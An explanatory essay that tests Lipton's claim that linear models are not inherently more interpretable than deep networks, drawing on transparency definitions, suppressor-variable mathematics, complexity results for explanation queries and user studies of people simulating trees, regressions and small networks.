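# Lipton's claim that linear models are not inherently more interpretable than deep networks

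## What Lipton claimed and how the argument runs

In machine learning, a model is fitted to past examples so that it can predict an outcome for new cases, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether a borrower will repay. People who rely on the predictions often want the model to be interpretable, which means, roughly, that a person can understand how it works. Arguments about interpretability often concern linear models, decision trees and deep networks. A linear model multiplies each input, or feature, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the most common variant, turns that sum into a probability. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no tests on features. A deep network passes the features through one or more hidden layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it.

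In 2015, Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, began to challenge the popular view that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than deep networks. He argues that "interpretable" has several meanings and that linear models are more interpretable in only some of them, so whether the view is true depends on which meaning is used.

Lipton cites Lou, Caruana and Gehrke's *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) for the view that linear models are more interpretable. They counted a model as interpretable if users can understand what each feature contributes, and they graded types of model with plus signs. Linear models got three for intelligibility and one for accuracy, while models with no restriction on their form, such as large ensembles of trees, got the reverse. Their data sets had between 6 and 90 features,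 few enough that a patient reader could go through every weight. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues likewise classed logistic regression and single trees as intelligible and neural networks as usually unintelligible. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) still rates deep learning as "barely interpretable" and simpler models higher.

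### From the 2015 post to the 2018 article

Lipton first made his case in April 2015 in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post on the data-science site KDnuggets. He starts with a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. He grants that if the model were small, a program could turn the largest contributions to a prediction into a sentence, saying for example that high sugar intake and a large body mass index raised the risk and frequent exercise lowered it a little. He then supposes that the model has a million features, as happens in genomics, and that the evidence is spread across all of them. A sentence about the few most prominent features would no longer faithfully describe what the model does.

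Lipton concludes in the post that deep networks may well be harder to understand than linear models when there are few features, because a network's individual parameters don't provide a simple explanation. For large data sets with highly correlated features, he finds it unclear whether networks are any less interpretable.

A year later, Lipton (2016) rebuilt the argument on explicit definitions in a workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which he revised in 2017. Section 4.1 of the revision is headed "Linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks." The version published in the magazine ACM Queue in 2018 keeps the claim and changes only a concession, slightly. In 2017 Lipton wrote that he knew of no theoretical reason why linear models should have the better record in studying nature; in 2018 he wrote that there "seems to be" none.

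Lipton made three more important changes between the workshop text and the later versions. In 2016 he treated oversized linear models and deep decision trees as no more transparent than deep networks. Later he wrote that they could count as less transparent than "comparatively compact" networks, which is a stronger claim but about much smaller networks. He also limited the advantage of networks in after-the-fact explanation to some kinds of explanation, and he added the trade-off over features, on which much of the argument now depends.

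### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which is an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information drawn from a trained model about its predictions and need not show how the model made them. He divides transparency into three kinds, which concern the whole model, its parts and the training procedure.

Simulatability is a property of the model as a whole. A model has it if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton wrote in 2016 that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters, but few could contemplate a thousand at once. Linear models are therefore simulatable only when they are small, and the same is true of trees and lists of rules.

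A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, a decision tree might test whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. Lipton warns that such weights can change, even in sign, depending on which other features are included. Linear models stop being decomposable when their inputs are so heavily engineered from the raw data that they no longer have a plain meaning.

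Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Lipton says that for linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface (how the error changes with the weights) and can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on previously unseen data. They have no such guarantee for deep networks. He concedes this advantage to linear models, though in the KDnuggets post he had observed that demands for interpretability mostly come from people outside machine learning, who want to know what the model is doing and seldom care about the properties of the algorithm that fitted it.

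Later writers adopted the three terms, but not always their meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods in its benchmark by Lipton's scheme, with linear models under decomposability and trees under simulatability. However, it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the path from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property of the finished model. Readers of recent work have to check which sense of the term is meant, because a trained deep network can also, in principle, be inspected line by line.

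### Counting the steps

Simulatability is the easiest of the three to make concrete, because one can count the calculations behind a prediction. A linear model with 10,000 non-zero weights needs 10,000 multiplications for one prediction. A network with 5 inputs, 3 hidden units and one output needs 18, because each hidden unit multiplies all 5 inputs by its own weights and the output unit multiplies the 3 hidden values by 3 more. The network also has to apply its nonlinear function three times, and both models have additions to do, but these steps don't change which model takes longer. At ten seconds a multiplication, a person with pencil and paper would finish the network's multiplications in three minutes and the linear model's in about 28 hours.

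| Model | Size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 20 non-zero weights | 20 weights | 20 multiplications |
| Linear model, 10,000 non-zero weights | 10,000 weights | 10,000 multiplications |
| Network, 5 inputs and 3 hidden units | 18 weights | 18 multiplications |
| Complete decision tree of depth 20 | 1,048,575 tests | 20 tests |

A complete decision tree of depth 20 has 2²⁰ − 1 test nodes, over a million, but any one case passes through only 20 of them. A person can therefore easily check one patient's prediction but has no hope of working out what the tree does with patients in general. For this reason, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests dividing simulatability into two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for each prediction. In a linear model or a fully connected network, the two coincide because every prediction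 uses every weight. Billa and colleagues kept their ordinary trees simulatable by capping the depth at six, which allows at most 63 tests.

The usual way to shrink an oversized linear model is to make it sparse. The lasso, a standard fitting method, penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero and removes those features from the calculation. Lipton accepts the common view that a sparse linear model is more interpretable than a dense one on the same inputs. But simulatability depends on how many weights remain. A lasso that discards 99% of a million features still leaves 10,000, the number in the table's linear model.

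Feature engineering can also undo the gain. If a modeller starts with 20 features and adds all their powers and products up to the third degree, the linear model has 1,770 terms. Billa and colleagues tested polynomial terms with a lasso and judged that the combination improves accuracy but reduces transparency because the number of terms grows so quickly.

Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that the ambiguity can span only a couple of orders of magnitude in the 2016 text, or several in the 2018 text. The 2018 range is generous, since three orders of magnitude above 20 parameters is 20,000, which would allow the 10,000-weight model to qualify. But his argument does not depend on the exact limit, because a model with a million weights would exceed it on any reading.

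Later work has accepted at least Lipton's point that a model's size affects its interpretability. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count linear regression and decision trees as interpretable, but add that models with hundreds of features and complex interactions, or very deep trees, no longer really are. According to a later survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a linear model's interpretability depends on both its size and whether its input features are meaningful.

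### Obscure features or obscure models

Nothing forces a linear model to use obscure inputs, so Lipton's point about features needs more argument than his point about size. His reason is accuracy. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, he says, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform comparably. As an example, he cites a study of intensive-care records that he co-authored. In the KDnuggets post, he had described a choice between simple models with uninterpretable features and simple features with uninterpretable models. His examples there include dimensionality reduction, which replaces many measurements with a few combinations of them. Each weight still applies to one input, but a doctor would no longer recognize what that input represents.

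Let x be the raw data and φ(x) the features that people compute from it. A linear model's prediction is then a weighted sum w·φ(x). The last layer of a deep network also takes a weighted sum, w·h(x), of values h(x) produced by the hidden layers. The difference is that people designed φ, whereas the network learned h in training. This favours linear models somewhat, because whoever wrote φ can usually say what each feature is, and a nurse can understand an engineered feature such as the slope of a patient's heart rate over 12 hours. Lipton's point therefore holds when the features are heavily engineered and weakens as they get simpler.

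Räz (2024), a philosopher replying to Lipton among others, accepts in *ML interpretability* that engineered features are a problem. He distinguishes understanding a model, which means grasping the function it computes, from using the model to understand the world, and argues that obscure features impair only the second. His argument holds if we start from the engineered features φ(x). But a patient who asks what would have changed the prediction can act only on the raw inputs x, and can't find the answer by looking at the weights.

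Lipton sees a further advantage for networks in their hidden layers. The hidden values h(x) form a representation of each case that people can visualize, describe in words or use to cluster cases. If a network classifies a tumour as malignant, for example, a program can find the earlier tumours with the closest hidden values, so that a doctor sees which past cases the network treats as similar. A linear model on the raw inputs has no such learned representation to search. Lipton does not claim that these matches show how the network works, and he warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading.

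He also makes two concessions to linear models. One concerns saliency maps, a popular post-hoc method for image networks that computes how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Such a map holds only locally, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. In a linear model, the response to feature i is the weight wᵢ, whatever the values of the other features. Räz lists this constancy among the properties that make linear models understandable and notes that no other kind of model has it. It holds for linear models of any size. Nobody could simulate one with a million weights, but each weight still gives the output's response to its feature for every input.

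Lipton also concedes that linear models appear to have the better track record for studying the natural world. He mentions regressions that could reveal the link between smoking and lung cancer, though he thinks post-hoc explanations of networks might conceivably serve as well. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he says a linear model is interpretable if that means simple, but "decidedly not" if it means explaining what dynamics in the world the model depends on. The two positions are compatible because a model can give scientists good hypotheses without explaining anything itself, but scientists then deserve much of the credit for the track record.

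### Which linear model, against which network?

The preceding paragraphs compare different pairs of models, and much of the disagreement about Lipton's claim comes from shifting between comparisons in this way. At least three comparisons are possible.

In its broadest form, the claim that linear models are inherently more interpretable means, taken literally, that every linear model is more interpretable than every network, so a single counterexample refutes it. The linear model with 10,000 weights and the network with 18 are a counterexample for simulatability.

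The counterexample disappears when both models receive the same features. With n features, a linear model needs at most n multiplications, while a fully connected network with one hidden layer of k units needs k(n + 1), which is always more. With 3 hidden units, the network needs 18 multiplications to the linear model's 5 for 5 features, and 30,003 to its 10,000 for 10,000 features. (A network with most of its connections cut could need fewer steps than a dense linear model, but the linear model could be pruned too.) Obscure features would make both models equally harder to understand. The linear model therefore does at least as well as the network on all three kinds of transparency in this comparison, and Lipton offers no argument to the contrary.

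A matched-accuracy comparison pairs a linear model with a network that predicts equally well, whatever features each needs. Lipton's trade-off concerns this kind of comparison. Logic alone cannot settle the result, because it depends on how often linear models need engineered features to match a network's accuracy and on how obscure those features are.

Lou and colleagues graded types of model whose formulas all used the same features, x₁ to xₙ. The ranking that Lipton attacks is therefore most naturally read as comparing models with the same inputs, and his counterexample based on size does not refute it. The trade-off over features is a stronger objection, because Lou and colleagues acknowledge in their own accuracy column that linear models often predict worst.

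### Two objections to the logic

One could object that comparing a huge linear model with a tiny network is unfair. Räz makes this objection more generally, arguing that every kind of model becomes less interpretable as the number of inputs grows, so high dimension is not a special weakness of linear models. The objection doesn't defeat Lipton's claim as he worded it. He denies that linear models are "strictly" or "intrinsically" more interpretable, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal ranking.

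This defence makes Lipton's claim less significant, since few people who prefer linear models believe they are always more interpretable than deep networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes the ranking as a convention that persists partly because applications rarely use a single-perceptron network. Such a network has one unit and no hidden layer, so it is in effect a linear model. Deployed networks are vastly larger, and the convention still holds for them as a rule of thumb. Lipton does establish that a linear model is not guaranteed to be simulatable, because simulatability also depends on the number of weights.

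The objection from decomposability is more serious. Lipton describes the choice between linear and deep models as often a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. This implies that the network is decomposable, which by his own definition requires meaningful inputs, parameters and calculations. A network on raw data meets at most the condition on inputs, and not always that, since a single pixel means little by itself. Its hidden weights have no plain description, as he had granted in 2015. A linear model on engineered features fails the condition on inputs, though each weight has a simple role and the calculation is a simple sum. Neither model is therefore fully decomposable. The 2015 post avoids this mistake and states his point better, because it contrasts simple models that use obscure features with obscure models that use simple features.

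Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, later treated the three kinds of transparency as nested levels, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable. Under that definition, the 18-weight network is not simulatable, because nobody can say what its hidden units stand for, and it no longer works as Lipton's counterexample. Lipton's own definitions don't nest the levels, and they seem more sensible here, because a person can carry out 18 multiplications correctly without knowing what the intermediate values mean.

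Considering the inputs and the model separately from the start removes the difficulty. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) divide interpretability into model interpretability, which concerns the model's structure, and variable interpretability, which concerns the variables it uses. They needed the distinction because they had transformed a decision rule's inputs to make it fairer. This produced a small, readable tree, but its thresholds were on a scale that meant nothing to the officials who would apply it, so they translated the thresholds back into the original units. A linear model on heavily engineered features has the same problem as the tree before translation, and often nobody has a way to translate it back.

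## What mathematics shows about weights, trees and networks

A linear model's weights may not have a plain meaning even when every input does, because a weight's sign can depend on which other features the model includes. Lipton gives the example, without figures, of flu vaccination, which can be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age.

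### How a vaccine's weight changes sign

Suppose 80% of 1,000 old people and 20% of 1,000 young people have had a flu vaccine. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 15% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the rates are 2% and 3%, so vaccinated people catch flu less often in both groups.

| Group | With vaccine | Flu cases | Without vaccine | Flu cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 | 200 | 30 |
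| Young | 200 | 4 | 800 | 24 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 | 1,000 | 54 |

A linear model whose only feature is vaccination can use only the bottom row, where the rates are 8.4% and 5.4%, so the vaccine's weight is +3 percentage points. Adding age as a feature changes that weight to −3, the average of the differences in the two age groups (−5 and −1), and gives old age a weight of +10.

Neither model contains a mistake. An insurer who knows who had the vaccine, but not how old they are, should expect more flu among those who had it. But if the vaccine causes the differences within each age group, a health official who took the +3 for an effect of the vaccine and stopped the programme would raise cases from 138 to 180.

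A deep network trained on vaccination alone would not help the official, because it would also learn the rates 8.4% and 5.4%. Given age as well, the network could fit all four rates exactly. The linear model could not, because it has to use one vaccine weight for everybody. It predicts a flu rate of 0.4% for vaccinated young people, when the true rate is 2%. The modeller could fix this by adding a third feature, the product of age and vaccination, but the vaccine's weight would then be −1 and would describe only the young.

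### Features that only cancel noise

The vaccine's weight was misleading because the model lacked a feature, but a weight can also mislead when no feature is missing. Suppose the outcome y equals a signal s, and d is a disturbance independent of s. The model receives two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, a linear model with weights 1 and −1 predicts y perfectly. The two weights are equal in magnitude, yet x₂ is uncorrelated with the outcome, because Cov(x₂, y) = Cov(d, s) = 0.

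The model still needs x₂. If s and d have the same variance, the best linear model on x₁ alone leaves half the variance of y unexplained. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor because it removes noise from another feature, though it does not predict the outcome by itself.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine two brain-imaging channels, one that records a brain signal mixed with heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

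As a remedy for linear models, they also propose multiplying the weights by the features' covariance matrix. The result is each feature's covariance with the model's output. In the example with s and d, it is proportional to (1, 0), so the suppressor correctly gets a value of zero. But somebody who has only the model can't do this calculation, because the features' covariances can't be read from its weights.

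*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example. The normal level of a blood marker or similar measurement differs between the sexes, so a model can diagnose a disease better by subtracting the baseline for the patient's sex. The paper concludes that such examples refute the notion that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong, since a doctor would easily understand a correction for sex. But the examples do show that a large weight should not be taken as evidence that a feature is associated with the disease.

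Post-hoc explanations often have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what popular explanation methods return for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case, gives the suppressor some importance. So do SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, and counterfactual explanations, which find the nearest case with a different prediction. Some methods that account for correlations in the data, including the covariance remedy, give the suppressor no importance.

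Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem, and they don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome. Suppressors are also no reason to prefer networks. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that several methods designed for networks return the weights when applied to a linear model, and Haufe and colleagues say that nonlinear models have the same problem. Constructed examples can't show how often large suppressor weights occur in practice.

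### Is linear regression a white box?

Salih and Wang (2024) answer no to the question in their title, *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* They raise eight objections of very uneven strength and recommend treating simple and complex models equally when it comes to interpretability.

The best mathematical argument for Lipton's claim concerns correlated features. People usually read a weight as the change in the prediction when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay constant, but in medical data the others rarely stay constant. In the extreme case, two features are identical throughout the training data. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and 7x₁ − 5x₂ then make the same predictions on those data, although x₂ has a weight of 0, 2 or −5. The guarantee that training a linear model reaches a unique solution also fails here, unless the modeller adds something to break the tie,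 such as a penalty on the squared weights.

Salih and Wang also object that modellers often rescale features before training, so that a weight no longer refers to a natural unit. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, illustrate the effect of units with an invented cancer score in which tumour size has a weight of 0.3 per square millimetre and percentage growth has a weight of 0.5. If size is measured in square centimetres instead, its weight becomes 30, and size looks far more important than growth, though no prediction has changed. We therefore can't rank features by their raw weights. But anyone who knows the scaling can convert the weights back, so this is a weaker objection than the one about correlation.

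Other objections on the list fail. Linear models can explain individual decisions, such as why a bank rejected somebody's mortgage application, though Salih and Wang say they can't. If each late payment lowers a linear credit score by 2 points, an applicant with three more late payments than average loses 6 points relative to the average. Fairness is also on the list, but a model can be unfair and perfectly understandable. Salih and Wang also note that a straight line misdescribes hotel bookings that rise with temperature and then fall. This is a reason to distrust the model's accuracy, but people can see the error because they understand that the model adds the same number of bookings for each extra degree.

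The general reply to Salih and Wang is that a weight describes exactly what the model does, even where it misleads people about the world. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) separates evidence, which is information taken from a model, from the interpretation people give it. In the flu example, the +3 is evidence. "The model predicts 3 points more flu for people who had the vaccine" is a correct interpretation, and "the vaccine causes flu" is a false one.

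A single weight in a network rarely has even the modest interpretation, because its effect on the prediction depends on many other weights. So a linear model is easier to understand than a network with the same inputs. But Salih and Wang are right that its simple formula doesn't exempt it from scrutiny when the aim is to learn about the world.

### Ranking models by the difficulty of questions about them

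A model's behavior can be hard to work out even when its formula is known. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) ranks models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions that a person might ask about their predictions. For a given question, one kind of model counts as more interpretable than another if answering the question for it falls in a lower complexity class, meaning roughly that the time needed grows more slowly as the models get bigger.

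They consider models that take yes-or-no features, written as 1 and 0, and accept or reject each case. Three of their questions are:

- What is the smallest number of features whose values must change to flip the prediction?
- What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take?
- If some features are fixed (or none are), how many of the possible inputs does the model accept?

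Suppose a linear model accepts a case if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 4, and all four features are 1. The sum is 10, so the model accepts. A sensible way to flip the prediction is to start with the feature that has the largest weight. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 5, so the model still accepts. Changing x₂ to 0 as well lowers the sum to 2, and the model rejects. No single change to 0 is enough, so flipping the prediction takes at least two changes.

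If x₁ = 1, the sum is at least 5 whatever the other features are, so feature 1 alone guarantees acceptance. The model therefore accepts all eight inputs with x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it accepts only the three inputs where x₂ = 1 and at least one of x₃ and x₄ is 1. In total, it accepts 11 of the 16 possible inputs.

Starting with the largest weight works for every linear model, because changing a feature shifts the sum by the same amount whatever the other features are. Networks have no such shortcut, because the effect of changing one feature can depend on the others. For example, a network might reject only cases in which x₃ and x₄ are both 0. If both are 1, changing either one alone leaves the prediction the same, so testing features one at a time would not reveal that changing both flips it.

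Barceló and colleagues proved the following results under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. A problem is "easy" if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" if no such method exists under those assumptions.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard |
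| Smallest set that guarantees it | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Whether a given set guarantees it | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Number of inputs accepted | Easy | Hard exactly, easy approximately | Hard, even approximately |

"Harder still" means the problem would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve ordinary hard problems (those in the class NP) in one step.

Counting the inputs that reach a linear model's threshold is hard because the number of possible inputs doubles with every feature. Four features give 16 inputs, but 50 give more than a quadrillion, and no shortcut gives an exact count for every choice of weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can add the features one at a time and keep a tally of how many combinations produce each sum. The count is easy for a tree of any size. A leaf reached after d tests on different features covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the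 2ⁿ possible inputs on n features, so a program only has to add up the inputs covered by the leaves that accept.

The results partly support the ranking that Lipton attacks. The smallest change and the smallest guarantee are easier to find for linear models than for networks. Exact counting is hard for both in the worst case, but linear models still have the advantage that the count can be approximated efficiently. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for ranking shallow networks above deep ones. Under a further assumption, and with limited weight precision, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

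However, a linear model in this framework is a network without hidden layers, so any method that answers a question for all networks also answers it for linear models. A question could therefore be equally hard for both, but it could not be harder for linear models. The discovery is that some questions are easier for linear models.

The framework also can't address Lipton's argument about engineered features, because it assumes that the features mean something to the person asking and doesn't penalize obscure ones. An answer such as "feature 1 alone guarantees acceptance" is of little use if nobody can say what feature 1 is.

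An answer that is easy to compute may still be too long for a person to use. Take a linear model with 10,000 features, all of weight 1, that accepts if the sum is at least 5,000. If every feature is 1, a computer can almost instantly find a smallest set of features that guarantees acceptance, but that set contains 5,000 features. Lipton raised this problem of evidence spread over very many features in 2015, and a fast algorithm doesn't solve it. Conversely, a network with 5 yes-or-no inputs has only 32 possible input combinations, so a patient person could answer every question in the table by trying them all. The theorems concern what happens as models grow, so they don't show that this network is harder to understand than the linear model with 10,000 weights.

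Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that worst cases may be a poor guide to how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can answer "what if" questions about a model themselves.

### Two linear models are already too many

Linear models lose their advantage on these questions when only a few are combined. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, in which several models vote on each prediction. With two linear models, it is already hard to find the smallest change to the input that flips the vote, or to check whether a given set of features guarantees the result. With five, finding the smallest such set is as hard as it is for neural networks.

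A simple case shows why two linear models are enough to create a hard problem. Suppose one model accepts when a weighted sum is at least 100 and the other accepts when the same sum is at most 100. If both must accept, the pair accepts only inputs whose sum is exactly 100. Deciding whether some selection of numbers adds up to an exact total is the subset-sum problem, a classic hard problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their proof.

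The voting causes the difficulty. Averaging the outputs of two linear regressions instead gives another linear regression, whose weights are the averages of the original weights. A vote between two linear models is closer to a small network, since each model acts like a hidden unit that switches on at a threshold. So the computational case for linear models applies to a single weighted sum and little else.

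For any fixed number of trees, by contrast, four of the five questions that Bassan and colleagues consider stay easy in the sense of the table. The exception is the smallest guarantee, which is hard even for one tree. The five questions are the four above and the calculation of Shapley values, the quantities SHAP is based on.

The number of trees must be fixed because the work can grow as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with 20 leaves each have 8,000 combinations of leaves, which a computer can check easily, while 100 such trees have 20¹⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones if explanations matter. This advice is about computation, and a person who has to read the trees might well prefer the shallow ones.

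### Redundant tests in decision trees

The tests on a single decision tree's path to a prediction can be read as an explanation of that prediction, but some of them may be unnecessary. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if one can drop at least one of its features and the remaining tests still guarantee the prediction.

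Sometimes redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose that a tree must accept a case if at least one of four features is 1. If the first feature it tests is 1, it can accept immediately. Otherwise, it faces the same problem with the three remaining features. One path must therefore be x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 1, or the same with the features in another order. The final test alone guarantees acceptance, so the other three are redundant. With m features, the path has m tests, though one is enough. Izza and colleagues prove that this holds for every tree that computes the rule correctly, including the smallest.

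Redundancy is also common in trees that people use as examples. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) finds it in a textbook tree with only three paths. Izza and colleagues found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant in published trees from algorithms designed to produce optimal, sparse trees. One path in such a tree tested five features when two were enough.

They also trained trees of depth six or less with a commercial tool designed for interpretability. Redundant paths made up 86% of all paths on a data set about cars, 33% on census data about adults' incomes, 5% on bank data and none on a set of handwritten digits. On the car data, 45% of the features on a redundant path were unnecessary on average.

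Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their conclusion depends heavily on that definition. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), which is just as critical of trees, concedes that a redundant explanation is still correct. A doctor who follows all five tests reaches the right prediction and can check every step, but may think three irrelevant symptoms mattered.

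The repair is also fast. A program can drop one feature at a time and check whether the remaining tests still rule out every leaf with a different prediction. If they do, the feature stays out. In the resulting set, no other feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. This set may not be the smallest possible, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that the smallest guarantee is hard to compute for trees.

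In linear models, too, calculating a prediction is different from explaining it. In the rule 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 4, the full calculation uses all four weights, although x₁ = 1 is enough to determine the result. A person can therefore simulate a model without knowing which of its inputs mattered.

Trees are also worse than linear models at representing some simple rules. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) considers a prediction that depends only on which of two features is larger, so the boundary is the diagonal line where they are equal. A linear model needs two weights for this, 1 and −1. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a staircase of 25 equal steps takes 49 tests and still gets 1% of cases wrong. Each path through the tree may be short, but none directly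 compares the two features.

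## Experiments on whether people can follow the models

To test whether people can follow a model, researchers show it to them and score their answers to questions about it.

### Following a tree, a logistic regression and a network

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the popular ranking most directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition right and said they had made a full effort. The models classified synthetic cases with 2, 3 or 5 features, and the features were named with letters so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject.

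For the tree, participants followed a diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet by multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the results and putting the total into a formula. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for every unit. Slack and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer of 3 units, though their screenshot of the worksheet shows two such layers.

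The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked participants for the model's new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The correct answer changed in half of the cases, and someone guessing would get each question right about 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Network |
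|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree won every comparison by a wide margin. Logistic regression beat the network on the changed input and on both questions together, but its lead on the original input was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two were equally easy, because Slack and colleagues multiplied every p-value by 28 to allow for the number of tests they had considered. Without this correction, the lead has a one-sided p-value of about 0.05. With it, the network's 54% on the changed input is not significantly different from guessing.

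Slack and colleagues suggest that people did similarly on the original input because the two worksheets were so alike. A worksheet sets out every step, leaving only arithmetic. The changed input is a better test of understanding. In the paper's example of a logistic regression, input a has a weight of 0.2, so raising a by 10 adds 2 to the total whatever the other inputs are. In its example of a network, lowering a from −85 to −89 changes two of the three values in the first hidden layer, but all three values in the second layer stay at 0 and the answer remains no. A participant could work this out only by tracing the change through both layers. The constant effect of each feature, which Räz counts among the advantages of linear models, therefore seems to help ordinary people too.

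People did well with trees even though the data did not suit trees. Logistic regression could classify every case correctly, so a straight boundary must have separated the classes. Slack and colleagues had rotated three of the four data sets, which presumably tilted the boundary so that a tree could only approximate it with horizontal and vertical steps. But each participant had to follow only one path through the tree, and accuracy fell as the paths got longer.

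This experiment compares models with the same inputs, and its results favour the common view that linear models are easier to interpret. It doesn't test Lipton's counterexample, which compares a small network with a linear model that has thousands of weights, because no logistic regression in the experiment had more than 5 weights. Slack and colleagues had planned to include a data set with 10 features but dropped it because pilot participants took too long.

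Every network also needed more operations than any logistic regression, so we can't tell whether people did worse with networks because of the type of model or because of the number of steps. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and some simulations took over half an hour, but nobody was given a tree or a logistic regression of that length.

### Two weights or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, revised 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues varied the size of a linear model. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either 2 features (bathrooms and floor area) or 8, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. On typical apartments, the small and large models gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups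 differed only in how the model was presented.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. The people who saw 2 weights came closest. Those who saw 8 weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments, among about 1,600 people.

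Two weights are evidently few enough for people to learn. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the model's two weights priced new apartments close to the model's prediction before seeing it. They had apparently learned the rule of $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

Lipton thought in 2016 that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters. He meant working through the whole calculation, so the poor result with 8 weights doesn't refute him. Participants received a flat $2.50 for a session with 22 apartments, so they had little reason to do eight multiplications for each one. The people who saw no weights did better, presumably by guessing from the predictions they had seen in training.

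The number of weights may not be the only reason for the poor result. In the larger model, the total number of rooms had a negative weight, which compensated for its overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. Correlated features can therefore make even a short list of weights hard to use.

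These experiments support Lipton's point that linear models become less simulatable as they grow, and they do so with far smaller models than his examples. But they didn't test a deep network, because the hidden models were also linear regressions. A fully connected network on the same 8 features would have had even more weights to show, and nothing in the results suggests that people would have done better with it.

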